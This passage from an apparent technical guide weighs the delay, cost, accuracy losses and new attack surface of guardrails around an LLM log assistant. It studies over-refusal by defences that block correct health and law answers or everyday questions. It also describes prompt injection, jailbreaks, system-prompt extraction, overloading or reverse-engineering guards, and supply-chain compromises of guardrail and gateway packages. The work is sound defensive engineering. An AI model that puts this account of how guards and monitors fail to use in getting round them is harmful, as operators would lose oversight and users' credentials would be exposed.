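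## How much time, money and usefulness does the defence layer cost?

Every safeguard described so far adds delay, uses computing power or interferes with some legitimate work. The delay is the easiest to calculate because it depends mainly on how the checks are connected to the back end.

### Delay in series and in parallel

If a check has to finish before the back end starts, the delays add up:

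T(series) = T(check) + T(back end)

If both start together and the system holds the answer until the check has finished, the user waits for the slower of the two:

T(parallel) = max(T(check), T(back end))

Suppose the log assistant's back end takes 2 seconds.

| Check | Time for the check | Total in series | Increase | Total in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 60 ms | 2.06 s | 3% | 2 s |
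| LLM judge | 1.2 s | 3.2 s | 60% | 2 s |

In parallel, neither check adds any delay, provided that the back end takes no action and releases no output before the verdict.

Holding back the output makes users wait longer for the first word, a delay that total response times don't show. Most chat services display an answer word by word as the LLM writes it. If the first word would normally appear after 0.3 seconds, a parallel judge delays it to 1.2 seconds, even though the complete answer still arrives after 2 seconds. With a judge that reads the finished answer, the user sees nothing for 3.2 seconds.

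Averages also hide slow requests, so engineers usually report percentiles, such as the 90th-percentile delay, within which nine requests in ten finish. If a request must pass ten independent checks, the chance that at least one check exceeds its own 90th-percentile delay is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the checks run at the same time, the request has to wait for the slowest one. For nine requests in ten to finish within a given limit, each check must then finish within it about 99 per cent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.9.

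A system that fails closed refuses a request when a check takes too long. A time limit set at the check's 99th-percentile latency will block 1 per cent of requests, whether or not they are harmful.

### Reading is cheap and writing is slow

An LLM judge is slow mainly because it generates its output one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the model, whereas it can read many input tokens at once. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running 11 defences against jailbreaks on six small open models. The table shows the average results per request for one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, on everyday questions.

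| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Delay | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 s | 3,005 J |
| Llama Guard: a second model checks the answer | 789 | 502 | 12.4 s | 2,988 J |
| SmoothLLM: the model answers several altered copies of the prompt | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 s | 17,883 J |

SmoothLLM multiplied output tokens, delay and energy by about six. Llama Guard added more than 700 input tokens without noticeably changing the delay. With or without SmoothLLM, the delay works out at roughly 25 ms per output token. At that rate, a judge takes 1.2 seconds to write a 48-token explanation and 25 ms to write "allow" or "block", plus the time to read the prompt in either case. However, a one-word verdict gives the analyst no reason for a refusal.

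Companies that rent a model usually pay by the token, with a higher price for output:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

At assumed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, 1,000 requests with the token counts in the table cost $4.17 without a defence, $5.59 with Llama Guard and $24.94 with SmoothLLM. Nearly all of SmoothLLM's extra cost comes from output tokens, while all of Llama Guard's comes from input tokens. A guard with long instructions and a short verdict can therefore be fast and still add about a third to the cost.

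### What researchers have measured

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compares three guards for an LLM programming tutor. The attackers are students who want complete solutions from the tutor. The first guard is the tutor's own set of rules, which checks for suspicious phrases, separates the student's text from the instructions and validates the output format. The second is Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier. The third is NeMo Guardrails, with GPT-4.1 judging each request.

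| Guard | Average delay | 95th percentile | Queries per second | Price per 1,000 queries | Attacks let through | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's own rules | 2.5 ms | 4.1 ms | About 400 | $0 | 46.3% | 0 of 111 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 74 ms | 86 ms | About 13 | $0 | 38.5% | 4 of 111 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 1,471 ms | 4,749 ms | Under 1 | $12.50 | 0% | 18 of 111 |

The prices cover only fees to an outside provider, so the two zeros leave out the cost of the company's own hardware. The throughput figures equal one second divided by the average delay, which suggests they describe a server handling one query at a time. A server that processes queries in batches could handle many more.

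False refusals depended on the settings. With a more permissive setting, NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the harmless queries and let through 2.4 per cent of attacks, taking about 1.7 seconds per query. With a higher threshold, Prompt Guard 2 also blocked no harmless queries but let through 40.7 per cent of attacks. Maiorano writes that no threshold matched the tutor's own rules on both measures while keeping the delay low, but the rules let through more attacks, at 46.3 per cent. On these figures, the rules' main advantage is that they are about 30 times faster than the classifier. With only 111 harmless queries, a score of zero is compatible with an actual false-refusal rate of up to about 2.7 per cent.

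The 369 attacks were less varied than their number suggests. All were synthetic single messages from six families, in English or Brazilian Portuguese, and the study does not report how many were distinct. The tutor's rules stopped every role-play attack in English and none in Portuguese, mostly because Portuguese rules were missing. Such uniform results also suggest that many of the attacks share their wording.

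Maiorano then sent the 171 attacks that had passed the tutor's rules to a GPT-4.1 tutor. The provider's filter stopped 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. Maiorano did not send the 198 attacks that the rules had blocked to the same tutor, so the study cannot show whether the rules prevented any harm.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster LLM judge that Uber runs in production. It checks each message to an agent, and each reply, against a list of the agent's purposes. Three features keep it fast. The judge writes a single token, and about 93 per cent of its input is the same instructions every time, so the server can store the result of processing them. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token.

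On one accelerator handling 5 to 50 requests per second, a single call to the model had a median delay of 19 to 25 ms and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61 ms, excluding delays from the application and the network. Each exchange needs two calls, one for the message and one for the reply. The 99th percentile rose to 104 ms at 50 requests per second, so a strict limit of 100 ms would cut off slightly more than 1 per cent of calls at that load. Pal and colleagues report that the guard wrongly blocks less than 1 per cent of legitimate interactions in production. If the system blocked every call that timed out, the time limit could therefore stop more legitimate interactions than the guard's own mistakes do.

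The server also rejects prompts above a fixed length before the judge reads them. These prompts make up 2.1 per cent of production traffic. If the application treats these rejections as refusals, they also make the system less useful, and the false-block rate may not include them.

Uber's choice of model shows how a few milliseconds can affect usefulness and security:

| Model | Median delay | Legitimate requests approved | General attacks approved |
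|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the one Uber chose | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |

The model Uber chose is 55 ms faster per call than the slowest of the three but misses about twice as many attacks. The smallest model would have saved another 14 ms but blocked a third to a half of legitimate requests.

AdvGuard has the narrower purpose of stopping users from extracting an application's hidden system prompt, often through a series of harmless-looking questions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues timed it on 1,000 consecutive queries with Llama 3.2 and a sequence length of 512 tokens in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). The average delay was 33 ms, the 95th percentile 55 ms and the 99th percentile 99 ms. AdvGuard handled 21.9 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler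 filters that consider each query separately.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, achieved zero added delay by running the guard alongside the model. Their setting is unusual because the server computes on encrypted text that it cannot read. The guard's verdict g is encrypted too, and is close to 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. Apart from some added noise, the server returns

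Z = g × Y + (1 − g) × R

where Y is the LLM's answer and R is a standard refusal. The user can't receive the answer without the verdict, because the server needs g to compute what it sends back. None of the three guards they tested added any delay, since each reached its verdict before the LLM had finished generating 200 tokens.

The tests used two high-end GPUs, one for the LLM and one for the guard. Llama Guard took about 140 GiB of extra memory, GradSafe about 110 and JBShield about 5. Llama Guard could instead share the LLM's memory, but the system then handled only eight requests at a time instead of 16. JBShield used the least memory but didn't lower the attack success rate, which was 11.0 per cent with or without it. Llama Guard lowered it to 7.1 per cent.

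These systems should not be ranked by speed, because they do different jobs and were timed in different ways. The tutor's guards check for students who want solutions, Uber's judge decides whether a message is within an agent's job, and AdvGuard checks only for prompt extraction. Some figures are averages and others are medians, and only some include a network connection. Results for the same model also vary with test conditions. Prompt Guard 2 handled about 13 queries per second in Maiorano's test, but it was one of the two filters that handled 35 to 39 in the test by Nayan and colleagues. Uber's judge had a median delay of 95 ms when Pal and colleagues compared models and 19 to 25 ms in their later load test. A company can learn how long a guard will delay its users only by timing it on its own hardware, with prompts of realistic length and under the heaviest load it expects.

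### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on every request and a costly one only when the cheap check finds something suspicious. If the cheap check takes t₁, the costly one takes t₂ and a share q of requests goes to the second stage, the average delay is

T = t₁ + q × t₂

When 5 per cent of requests go on from the 60 ms classifier to the 1.2-second judge, the average delay is 120 ms, a tenth of what it would be with the judge alone. The delay is 60 ms for most requests and 1.26 seconds for those that reach the judge.

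The first stage can tolerate false alarms because an alarm only sends the request to the judge. If the judge refuses one in ten of the legitimate requests it receives, the overall false-refusal rate is about 0.5 per cent. False refusals would accumulate if each layer could refuse requests on its own. The drawback is that the system stops an attack only if both stages detect it, since attacks that the classifier misses never reach the judge. If the classifier flags 99 per cent of attacks and the judge detects 95 per cent of those, the cascade stops about 94 per cent.

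The saving disappears if the first stage is unsure too often. In the two-stage test by Lan and colleagues, more than 91 per cent of inputs had to go to the judge. At that rate, the average delay here would be about 1.15 seconds. A log assistant could have a milder version of this problem. If its classifier flagged 31 per cent of harmless questions, as Shire and Kim's classifier did with public security-related prompts, the average delay would be about 0.43 seconds, and the analysts with the most relevant questions would wait longest.

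Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much a cascade can save at scale. They target jailbreaks that extract dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, not prompt injection in general. For the first generation, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, used an LLM to generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The second classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so the user doesn't have to wait for a complete answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the system added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

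*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the second generation. The first stage includes a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to values the model already computes internally, so it adds almost no computation. Suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier that reads the prompt and answer together.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Both classifiers check all traffic | Cheap check on all traffic, larger classifier on suspicion |
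| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% |

The classifiers would refuse about 500 requests in a million instead of 3,800. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system needs one-fortieth of the computing power required to run their larger classifier on every exchange. If the second stage uses as much computing power per exchange as that classifier, it can run on at most 2.5 per cent of exchanges. Anthropic made these measurements on its own traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or security. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't copy the probe, because it has no access to the model's internal values.

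AdvGuard is also a cascade, but its last stage mainly improves accuracy. A small classifier checks each query, and the software groups queries with similar meanings. A neural network then checks only the groups whose total similarity is unusually high. On one collection of real conversations, this last stage cut the false-alarm rate from 6.7 to 3.2 per cent and missed none of the attacks.

A two-stage defence also requires maintaining two systems. Pal and colleagues tried a cascade that compared each message with stored examples and sent only the unclear cases to the LLM. They rated its accuracy as high but rejected it because they would have had to maintain both the LLM and a database of examples for every agent. The cascade's saving also mattered less because their single judge was already fast.

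### Losses on legitimate tasks

A defence can also make the back end less useful by blocking correct answers or adding instructions that distract the model. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions on health, law and mathematics, and instructions whose results a program can check. They also measured refusals on everyday questions and how many of 250 unsafe prompts each defended model still answered. GPT-4o-mini classified the responses as answers or refusals, and the researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand.

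The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. Self-Defend has the model examine a request before answering it, and Intention Analysis has it identify the user's intention first. The perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as the strings of random characters in some jailbreaks.

| Defence | Mathematics problems correct | Health questions correct | Law questions correct | Everyday questions fully refused | Unsafe prompts answered |
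|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 53 | 31 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| Perplexity filter | 81 | 53 | 31 | 42.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama Guard | 81 | 15 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 55 | 51 | 31 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Intention Analysis | 62 | 18 | 20 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Self-Defend | 81 | 14 | 30 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

Llama Guard could make a medical system much less useful. It refused few everyday questions and left mathematics scores unchanged, but health scores fell from 53 to 15 per cent and law scores from 31 to 9. The benchmark's questions have up to ten possible answers, so these scores are close to guessing. The two other models in the published accuracy results, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, lost similar amounts. A company that tested Llama Guard only on everyday questions would have missed these losses. Llama Guard can only pass or block an answer, so it presumably blocked many correct answers because of their subject.

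Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based filters such as the perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants, because these preserve accuracy and add little overhead. But by their own figures, the perplexity filter refused 43 to 45 per cent of everyday questions across the six models, and on Llama it barely reduced the share of unsafe prompts answered. The refusal figures may be wrong, though, because the average output on everyday questions became slightly longer with the filter, when thousands of short refusals should have made it shorter. A builder considering this filter should measure its refusals again before relying on either result.

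Extra instructions lowered usefulness the most. PriorityGoal, an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, reduced the mathematics score from 81 to 8 per cent on Llama and from 80 to 2 per cent on Qwen2. Long prompts easily confuse small models, so a larger model's score would probably fall less, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the defences on any leading commercial model.

Defences that limit a system's structure also have drawbacks. CaMeL, for example, makes more model calls and completes fewer tasks. The most informative test of any defence uses the back end's real work. A team could run the log assistant on several hundred past cases with known answers, once with the defence layer on and once with it off, and count each refusal as a wrong answer. The difference between the two scores covers both blocked answers and worse ones, and the team can compare it with the security benefit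 if that is also counted in cases.

### Setting a delay budget

Uber set its latency budget as a fixed fraction of the host application's response time, which led to a target of less than 100 ms per call at the 90th percentile. This is a sensible way to start, because users may not notice a delay in a slow service that they would notice in a fast one. The budget has to cover network time as well as model time, and the team has to divide it among the checks that run in series.

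For a chat service with a 2-second back end, a latency budget of 5 per cent is 100 ms, or 50 ms per check if the service checks both the question and the answer. Keyword rules and schemas fit easily, and so does a small classifier on fast hardware. A one-token judge like Uber's would fit at its median delay but not at its 90th percentile. A judge that writes an explanation would have to run in parallel, which delays the first word, or at the end of a cascade. Since chat users notice the wait for the first word most, the team should set a budget for the first word as well as for the complete answer.

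An agent needs a time and money budget for the whole task. Suppose it makes 20 tool calls, each taking 2 seconds including the LLM's planning. A 60 ms check on every call adds 1.2 seconds to the 40-second task, while a judge that takes 1.2 seconds per call adds 24 seconds. At $12.50 per 1,000 checks, the judge also adds 25 cents per task. It makes more sense to check every call with ordinary code and use the judge only for consequential ones, such as deleting a file or changing a firewall setting. If three of the 20 calls are consequential, the judge adds 3.6 seconds, or 9 per cent, to the task. If a person has to approve the action anyway, the judge can run while the system waits.

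A few extra minutes hardly matter in an investigation after the fact. The redesigned log pipeline makes a separate LLM call for each record containing outside text. At one second per call, 3,000 records take 50 minutes one at a time, or one minute if 50 calls run at once. If each call reads 500 tokens and writes five, the whole night costs about $3 at the prices assumed earlier. The company could afford to check every record a second time with a solver or a different kind of model.

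The analyst's attention is the scarcest resource here. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would give her 30 false alarms a night, which would take an hour at two minutes each. A second check that removes half of them would save her 30 minutes for about $3 of computing, or far less if it reads only the flagged records.

If the intruder is still in the system, the analyst can't wait for the full report, so the pipeline can show her results as they become available. Ordinary code can report failed logins, deletions and a switched-off log within seconds, without an LLM. She can then start locking accounts while the slower checks process the remaining records.

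## Does the defence layer give attackers something new to attack?

The defence layer is also software, and it often sits where every request passes and where the system's keys are stored. Adding it enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can send input to a system or tamper with it. The added danger depends on what each new part can do.

### The log assistant before and after

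Suppose the log assistant starts as one program with a read-only credential for the logs and a single key to a rented LLM. The company then adds a schema check, an LLM judge, a store of expert templates and a gateway. A gateway is a server that forwards requests from a company's applications to its LLM providers. It holds the providers' keys, tracks spending and can run the checks.

| Part | Before | Added with the defence layer | What an attacker could gain | Control that limits it |
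|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsers | One for log files | One for requests, one for the judge's verdicts | A crash, or a request that the two parts read differently | Parse each request once; limit its length |
| Models | The back end's LLM | The judge | Approval of a hostile request, or a long queue | No tools or keys for the judge; a time limit |
| Policies and templates | Instructions in the program's code | A store of templates, rules and thresholds | Influence over every later answer | Approval of each change by a second person |
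| Credentials | Log access, one model key | Keys for several providers and for the gateway's database | Free use of the models, and access to other applications' data | A separate, short-lived key for each application |
| Logs | The cloud logs under investigation | Records of requests, verdicts and blocked text | Details of the investigation, personal data, stray passwords | A short list of fields to record |
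| Administrative interface | The program's settings file | The gateway's web console | The power to switch off checks or create keys | No access from the public internet |
| Software packages | A few libraries | Gateway and guardrail libraries, with their own dependencies | Code that runs with the assistant's permissions | Exact versions; few secrets within reach |

### Which additions raise the risk?

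A reviewer can compare the parts by assuming that an attacker fully controls one of them, then asking what the attacker can do that was impossible before the company added it. The schema check is the safest addition if it runs as a separate process, has no keys or network access, and can return only "allow" or "refuse". An attacker who controlled it could allow everything, which would leave the company with the unprotected assistant it had before, or refuse everything, which would cause an outage. The outage would be a new harm, but people would notice it quickly.

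The template store is more dangerous because it supplies part of the prompt. An attacker who can edit a template can replace the expert's words with an instruction in every prompt that uses it. The gateway is riskier still because its keys also work outside the log assistant. Someone who steals a key could run models at the company's expense and, if other applications share the gateway, read their requests.

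The comparison with the earlier system holds only if nobody relaxed another control when adding the check. If the team let a previously read-only assistant change firewall settings because a judge would review each change, and the judge approves everything, the company is worse off than before.

A component's permissions also matter more than its intended job. A guardrail library installed in the same Python program as the assistant can read every key the program can, even if the library's functions only return a verdict. In May 2026, attackers exploited this kind of access through guardrails-ai, a library that checks an LLM's inputs and outputs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined it.

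OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), a record in a public database of open-source software flaws, describes a worm that stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages. The maintainers found that the attack began with an employee's stolen access token for GitHub, which hosts the project's code, according to the security company Gurucul (2026). CraftedSignal's *Malicious guardrails-ai 0.10.1 Package Published to PyPI* (2026) reports that the maintainers invalidated the API keys for their own services on 13 May. They found no evidence that user data had left through their systems, according to CIRCL's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026). But the malware ran on users' own machines, so anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 still had to replace every credential it could have reached.

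### Two attacks on one gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway. Researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) say it appeals to attackers because it sits between applications and several AI providers, so it often has access to API keys and other secrets.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of the package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI on 24 March 2026. The added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and secrets in environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), then sent them to an outside address. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock, a security company, later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

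Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM also warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 without pinning the version may be affected. It makes sense for users to go by this longest window.

The attackers appear to have got in through a security tool. LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had already compromised. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) traces the malicious uploads to a token exposed this way. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in, but not all at once. It believes the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones.

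After the attack, LiteLLM replaced the maintainers' credentials, hired investigators and paused releases. It published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release process with isolated environments. LiteLLM (2026) set principles for the new process that include limiting what each package can access and reducing the number of sensitive environment variables.

These measures did not prevent a second attack. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Help Net Security reports that the attacker used one engineer's GitHub account to change the release process and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it and a third's to delete records. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company normally restricted publishing to one account tied to an office laptop, but had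 widened release rights that week so two engineers could ship fixes daily.

LiteLLM first said that the attacker had found the engineers' tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Claude Code, a programming agent, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that logs responses then logs the token too. LiteLLM (2026) later warned that parts of this interim account were inaccurate or incomplete. It also wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". If the interim account is right about the tokens, those controls were less independent than they looked, because approval by a second engineer adds little when both engineers' tokens are in the same log.

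In the October attack, a valid signature did not help because the hijacked process had produced it. Reviewing the public source code would not have helped either, because according to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), the code for version 1.107.0 was clean and the malware entered when somebody built or uploaded the package. However, the same record includes an entry from Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, which found nothing malicious in 1.107.0. The record doesn't explain the contradiction, and the entry may describe a different build.

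LiteLLM withdrew the release, advised users to return to 1.106.2 and replaced its signing key. In November it announced that it had stopped using a stored signing key. This leaves attackers one fewer secret to steal, but it probably would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker used the release process itself. Users had little time to react. About four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen cloud credentials and checking whether they gave access to AI models.

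Teams that installed only exact versions they had already reviewed would have avoided both attacks. In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image (a packaged copy of the program and everything it needs to run) was safe because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the image labelled "latest" contained the malware for about two and a half hours.

### Flaws in the gateway's own checks

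A team that keeps an old version also keeps its flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on a safe version such as 1.82.6, but that version had a flaw in the code that checks API keys. LiteLLM (2026) describes this flaw and several others that it fixed in 2026:

| Flaw | What it could expose | Who could exploit it | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail logs that included request headers | API keys and other credentials, as readable text | Administrators with access to spending logs, and anyone with access to the monitoring system | Resolved; reported on 18 March |
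| CVE-2026-35030, a login bypass | The gateway | Outsiders, if the operator had enabled a login method that is off by default | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208, SQL injection in the key check | The gateway's database | Presumably anyone able to submit a key | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-30623, command injection through a library for connecting tools | The gateway's machine | Anyone with a valid key | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710, a login bypass through a forged web header | Management functions | Outsiders, under three specific conditions | 1.84.0 |

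The logging flaw came directly from the defence layer. When a customer-written guardrail returned the whole request along with its verdict, LiteLLM logged everything, so the credentials in the request header ended up in the log without any attack.

The SQL injection flaw in the key check is a more familiar mistake. It weakens LiteLLM's claim that outsiders could not exploit the command injection flaw without a valid key. The releases just before the fixes contained both flaws, so an attacker might have used the faulty key check to get access and then run commands.

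Reports of these flaws are not evidence that attackers used them. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how LiteLLM compares with other gateways, because a gateway that nobody examines closely would have fewer reported flaws. After March, the company behind LiteLLM paid for an outside audit and offered rewards for finding vulnerabilities.

### Failing open or failing closed

The defence layer can also cause harm by breaking down. Suppose the check and the back end are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently. If the system fails closed, it works only when both do:

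0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998, or 99.8 per cent

If it fails open, it stays available 99.9 per cent of the time, but some requests go through unchecked.

| Over one year | Fails closed | Fails open |
|---|---|---|
| No service | 17.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Service without checks | None | 8.8 hours |

Failing open seems a good trade-off when outages are random. If 1,000 of a million requests are hostile and the filter detects 95 per cent of those, it misses 50 while it is working. Outages would expose the system to about one more.

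The calculation changes if attackers can time their requests. They can wait for an outage or try to cause one, and a filter that fails open will then stop none of their requests. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, report that attackers can overload LLM-based guards and so delay every agent that shares them. A strict limit on the guard's output prevents endless delays, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the system must still fail open or closed when the guard reaches the limit.

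The guard's own dependencies lower availability further. If a gateway stops whenever its database or its cache (a store for temporary data) does, and each of these is also available 99.9 per cent of the time, a system that fails closed has four parts in series:

0.999⁴ = 0.996, or about 35 hours without service a year

Two of the outages LiteLLM describes involved such dependencies. In April 2026, when customers' databases stopped responding, the gateway typically froze for 30 to 120 seconds while trying to reconnect. Its supervising software treated the frozen gateway as failed and shut it down, so a brief database fault became a full outage.

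In September, one customer's cache was unreachable while an LLM provider kept failing. A recent change had made the gateway hide credentials in its records of failed attempts, but a bug in how it copied those records roughly doubled their size with every retry. At that rate, a one-kilobyte record would grow to about 34 gigabytes after 25 retries. One process reached 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's service went down.

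Some products let the operator choose whether requests go through when a guardrail fails. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* introduced a setting that makes guardrail failures "degrade gracefully instead of blocking the request". The wording makes failing open sound harmless. An operator who turns this setting on should at least count the unchecked requests and raise an alarm when the number rises.

A system can fail open in some places and closed in others. If the log assistant has only read access and the analysts are trusted, a judge that screens their questions could fail open with little risk. The check on text from strangers should fail closed for each record, so that an unchecked record counts as suspicious and never reaches the LLM. Actions that nobody can undo, such as wiping a disk, should wait until the check works again.

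If the judge stops responding, the assistant could also switch to a stricter mode in which the front end accepts only requests from a closed menu, which ordinary code can check. The analyst couldn't ask free-text questions during the outage, but she could still list last night's failed logins.

### Making the guard less useful to an attacker

The guard should have few privileges. A judge needs only the text it is judging and a way to return a verdict, not credentials for the cloud logs or keys to other models. Running it as a separate process enforces this even if an attacker replaces its code, as happened with guardrails-ai. The gateway does need the providers' keys, so the company can give each application its own key with a spending limit. A key stolen from the log assistant would then not work for the billing system.

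The assistant and the gateway should be able to read the templates but not edit them, and the person who proposes a policy change should not be able to approve it. The proposer's and approver's credentials should be stored separately so that one log or laptop doesn't expose both.

The LiteLLM version that introduced the setting for guardrail failures also lets individual teams attach and manage their own guardrails. A forensics team probably knows better than a central office which requests are normal in its work. But if a team can also remove company-wide checks, an attacker needs only one account in that team to do the same. It would be safer to let teams add restrictions and require central approval to loosen them, much as permissions in Rajagopalan and Rao's signed prompts can only shrink.

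Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, found that an outsider can approximate a guard's policy from its answers. Keeping the policy secret therefore offers less protection, and builders should keep sensitive facts, such as the name of an employee under investigation, out of the rules.

The guard should have limits on input length, output length and time for each request. An attacker can do little to lengthen the output of a judge that, like Uber's, writes a single token. The time limit matters most when many users share a judge. If the judge can handle ten requests at once and each may take up to 60 seconds, ten slow requests can reduce it to one verdict every six seconds. With a two-second limit, it still returns at least five verdicts a second.

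Sixty seconds is a realistic default. LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* uses it for calls to one outside guardrail service, though operators can lower it. Limiting how many checks one user can run at once would keep a single account from filling all ten places.

Finally, the guard should log little sensitive text. It handles patients' symptoms, questions about suspects and sometimes passwords that users paste in by mistake. For routine monitoring, the time, the template number, the verdict and the delay are usually enough. Here too, an allowlist of fields is safer than a filter that removes secrets. LiteLLM's *v1.98.0* switched one of its logging tools to an allowlist, which cut the recorded fields from 52 to 38. Removing fields later may break dashboards and alerts that customers have built on them, so it is easier to start with a short list.

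This rule conflicts with the need to keep full prompts and outputs when an answer may serve as evidence. The company can resolve this by storing the two kinds of record separately. The gateway's everyday log would contain a random case number in place of the text, and the full record would go to an encrypted store that only the investigators can open. An intruder who reached the log would learn that an analyst had asked about a login at 02:14, but not whose login it was.

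## What does it take to keep both parts working as they change?

Suppose the cloud provider starts letting customers share a copy of a server's disk through a web link. Its logs now contain a new type of event, "CreateDiskLink". An intruder could use such a link to steal a whole disk, so the log assistant needs to recognise the event. Although the assistant's code hasn't changed, both of its parts are now out of date because their shared ontology has no entry for disk links.

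If the analyst asks, "Did anyone share a disk last night?", the front end finds no matching template and refuses. That is a nuisance, but she knows about it, whereas the back end's error is harder to notice. Its code files the unfamiliar records under "other", and the LLM may mistake a copied disk for a routine backup. If she asks her usual question about an intrusion, the front end accepts it, and the assistant may report "no sign of intrusion" even though data was stolen that night.

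### Who notices, and what to update first

The provider's announcement probably goes to the engineers who run the company's cloud account, and they may not know that a forensic assistant depends on a list of event types. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and their interdependencies, which would tell the engineers whom to warn. It is more reliable to have code compare each night's event types with the ontology and report any that the ontology lacks. Refused questions can also point to a missing event type, but only after an analyst has had a reason to ask about it.

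The order of the updates matters:

1. Code immediately starts treating unknown events as unreadable records, which blocks the verdict "no sign of intrusion".
2. A forensic expert defines the new event, including when it is suspicious and which of its fields an outsider can write. The link's name, for example, might be free text.
3. Engineers update the back end's parser, rules and templates. If the provider keeps the new events in a separate log, the assistant's read-only credential also needs access to that log.
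4. Testers run old and new cases through both parts.
5. The front end starts accepting questions about disk links.

If the front end changed first, the analyst could ask about disk links and get an unqualified "no" from a back end that can't recognise them. To retire an event type, the team should reverse the order, so the front end stops accepting questions about it before the back end loses the definition. The team should also archive the old definition, because an investigation may need it to interpret logs from months earlier.

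Other changes can affect both parts too:

| Change | Possible fault in the front end | Possible fault in the back end |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | A guard that reads the model's internal values flags different requests | The same prompt produces a different verdict |
| An edited template | A question matches the wrong template | The answer no longer has the expected format |
| A renamed ontology entry | It refuses questions that use the old name | A rule that uses the old name never applies |
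| A tool with a new option | A policy that checks only the old options lets the new one through | The planner uses the option wrongly |
| A new regulation | It accepts a question that the law now forbids | It applies the old rule |
| A new attack | It doesn't recognise the attack | The LLM follows the injected instruction |

### When a model update moves the threshold

A classifier that reads only the request, such as Prompt Guard, gives the same scores whichever model the back end uses. A probe's scores depend on the back-end model because the probe reads that model's internal values. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens when a company replaces the model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They made 18 comparisons using 16 public model updates, with each threshold initially set to flag 1 per cent of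 harmless prompts.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. If analysts asked 200 legitimate questions a day, they would get about 30 false refusals instead of two. Yet AUROC, which depends only on how the prompts rank, never changed by more than 0.0058, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have missed nearly all of these failures. An update can raise every score by a similar amount, which leaves the ranking intact but pushes many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold.

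The repair takes little work and needs no new labels. The team stores a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the new model and sets a new threshold that flags 1 per cent of them. This restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study.

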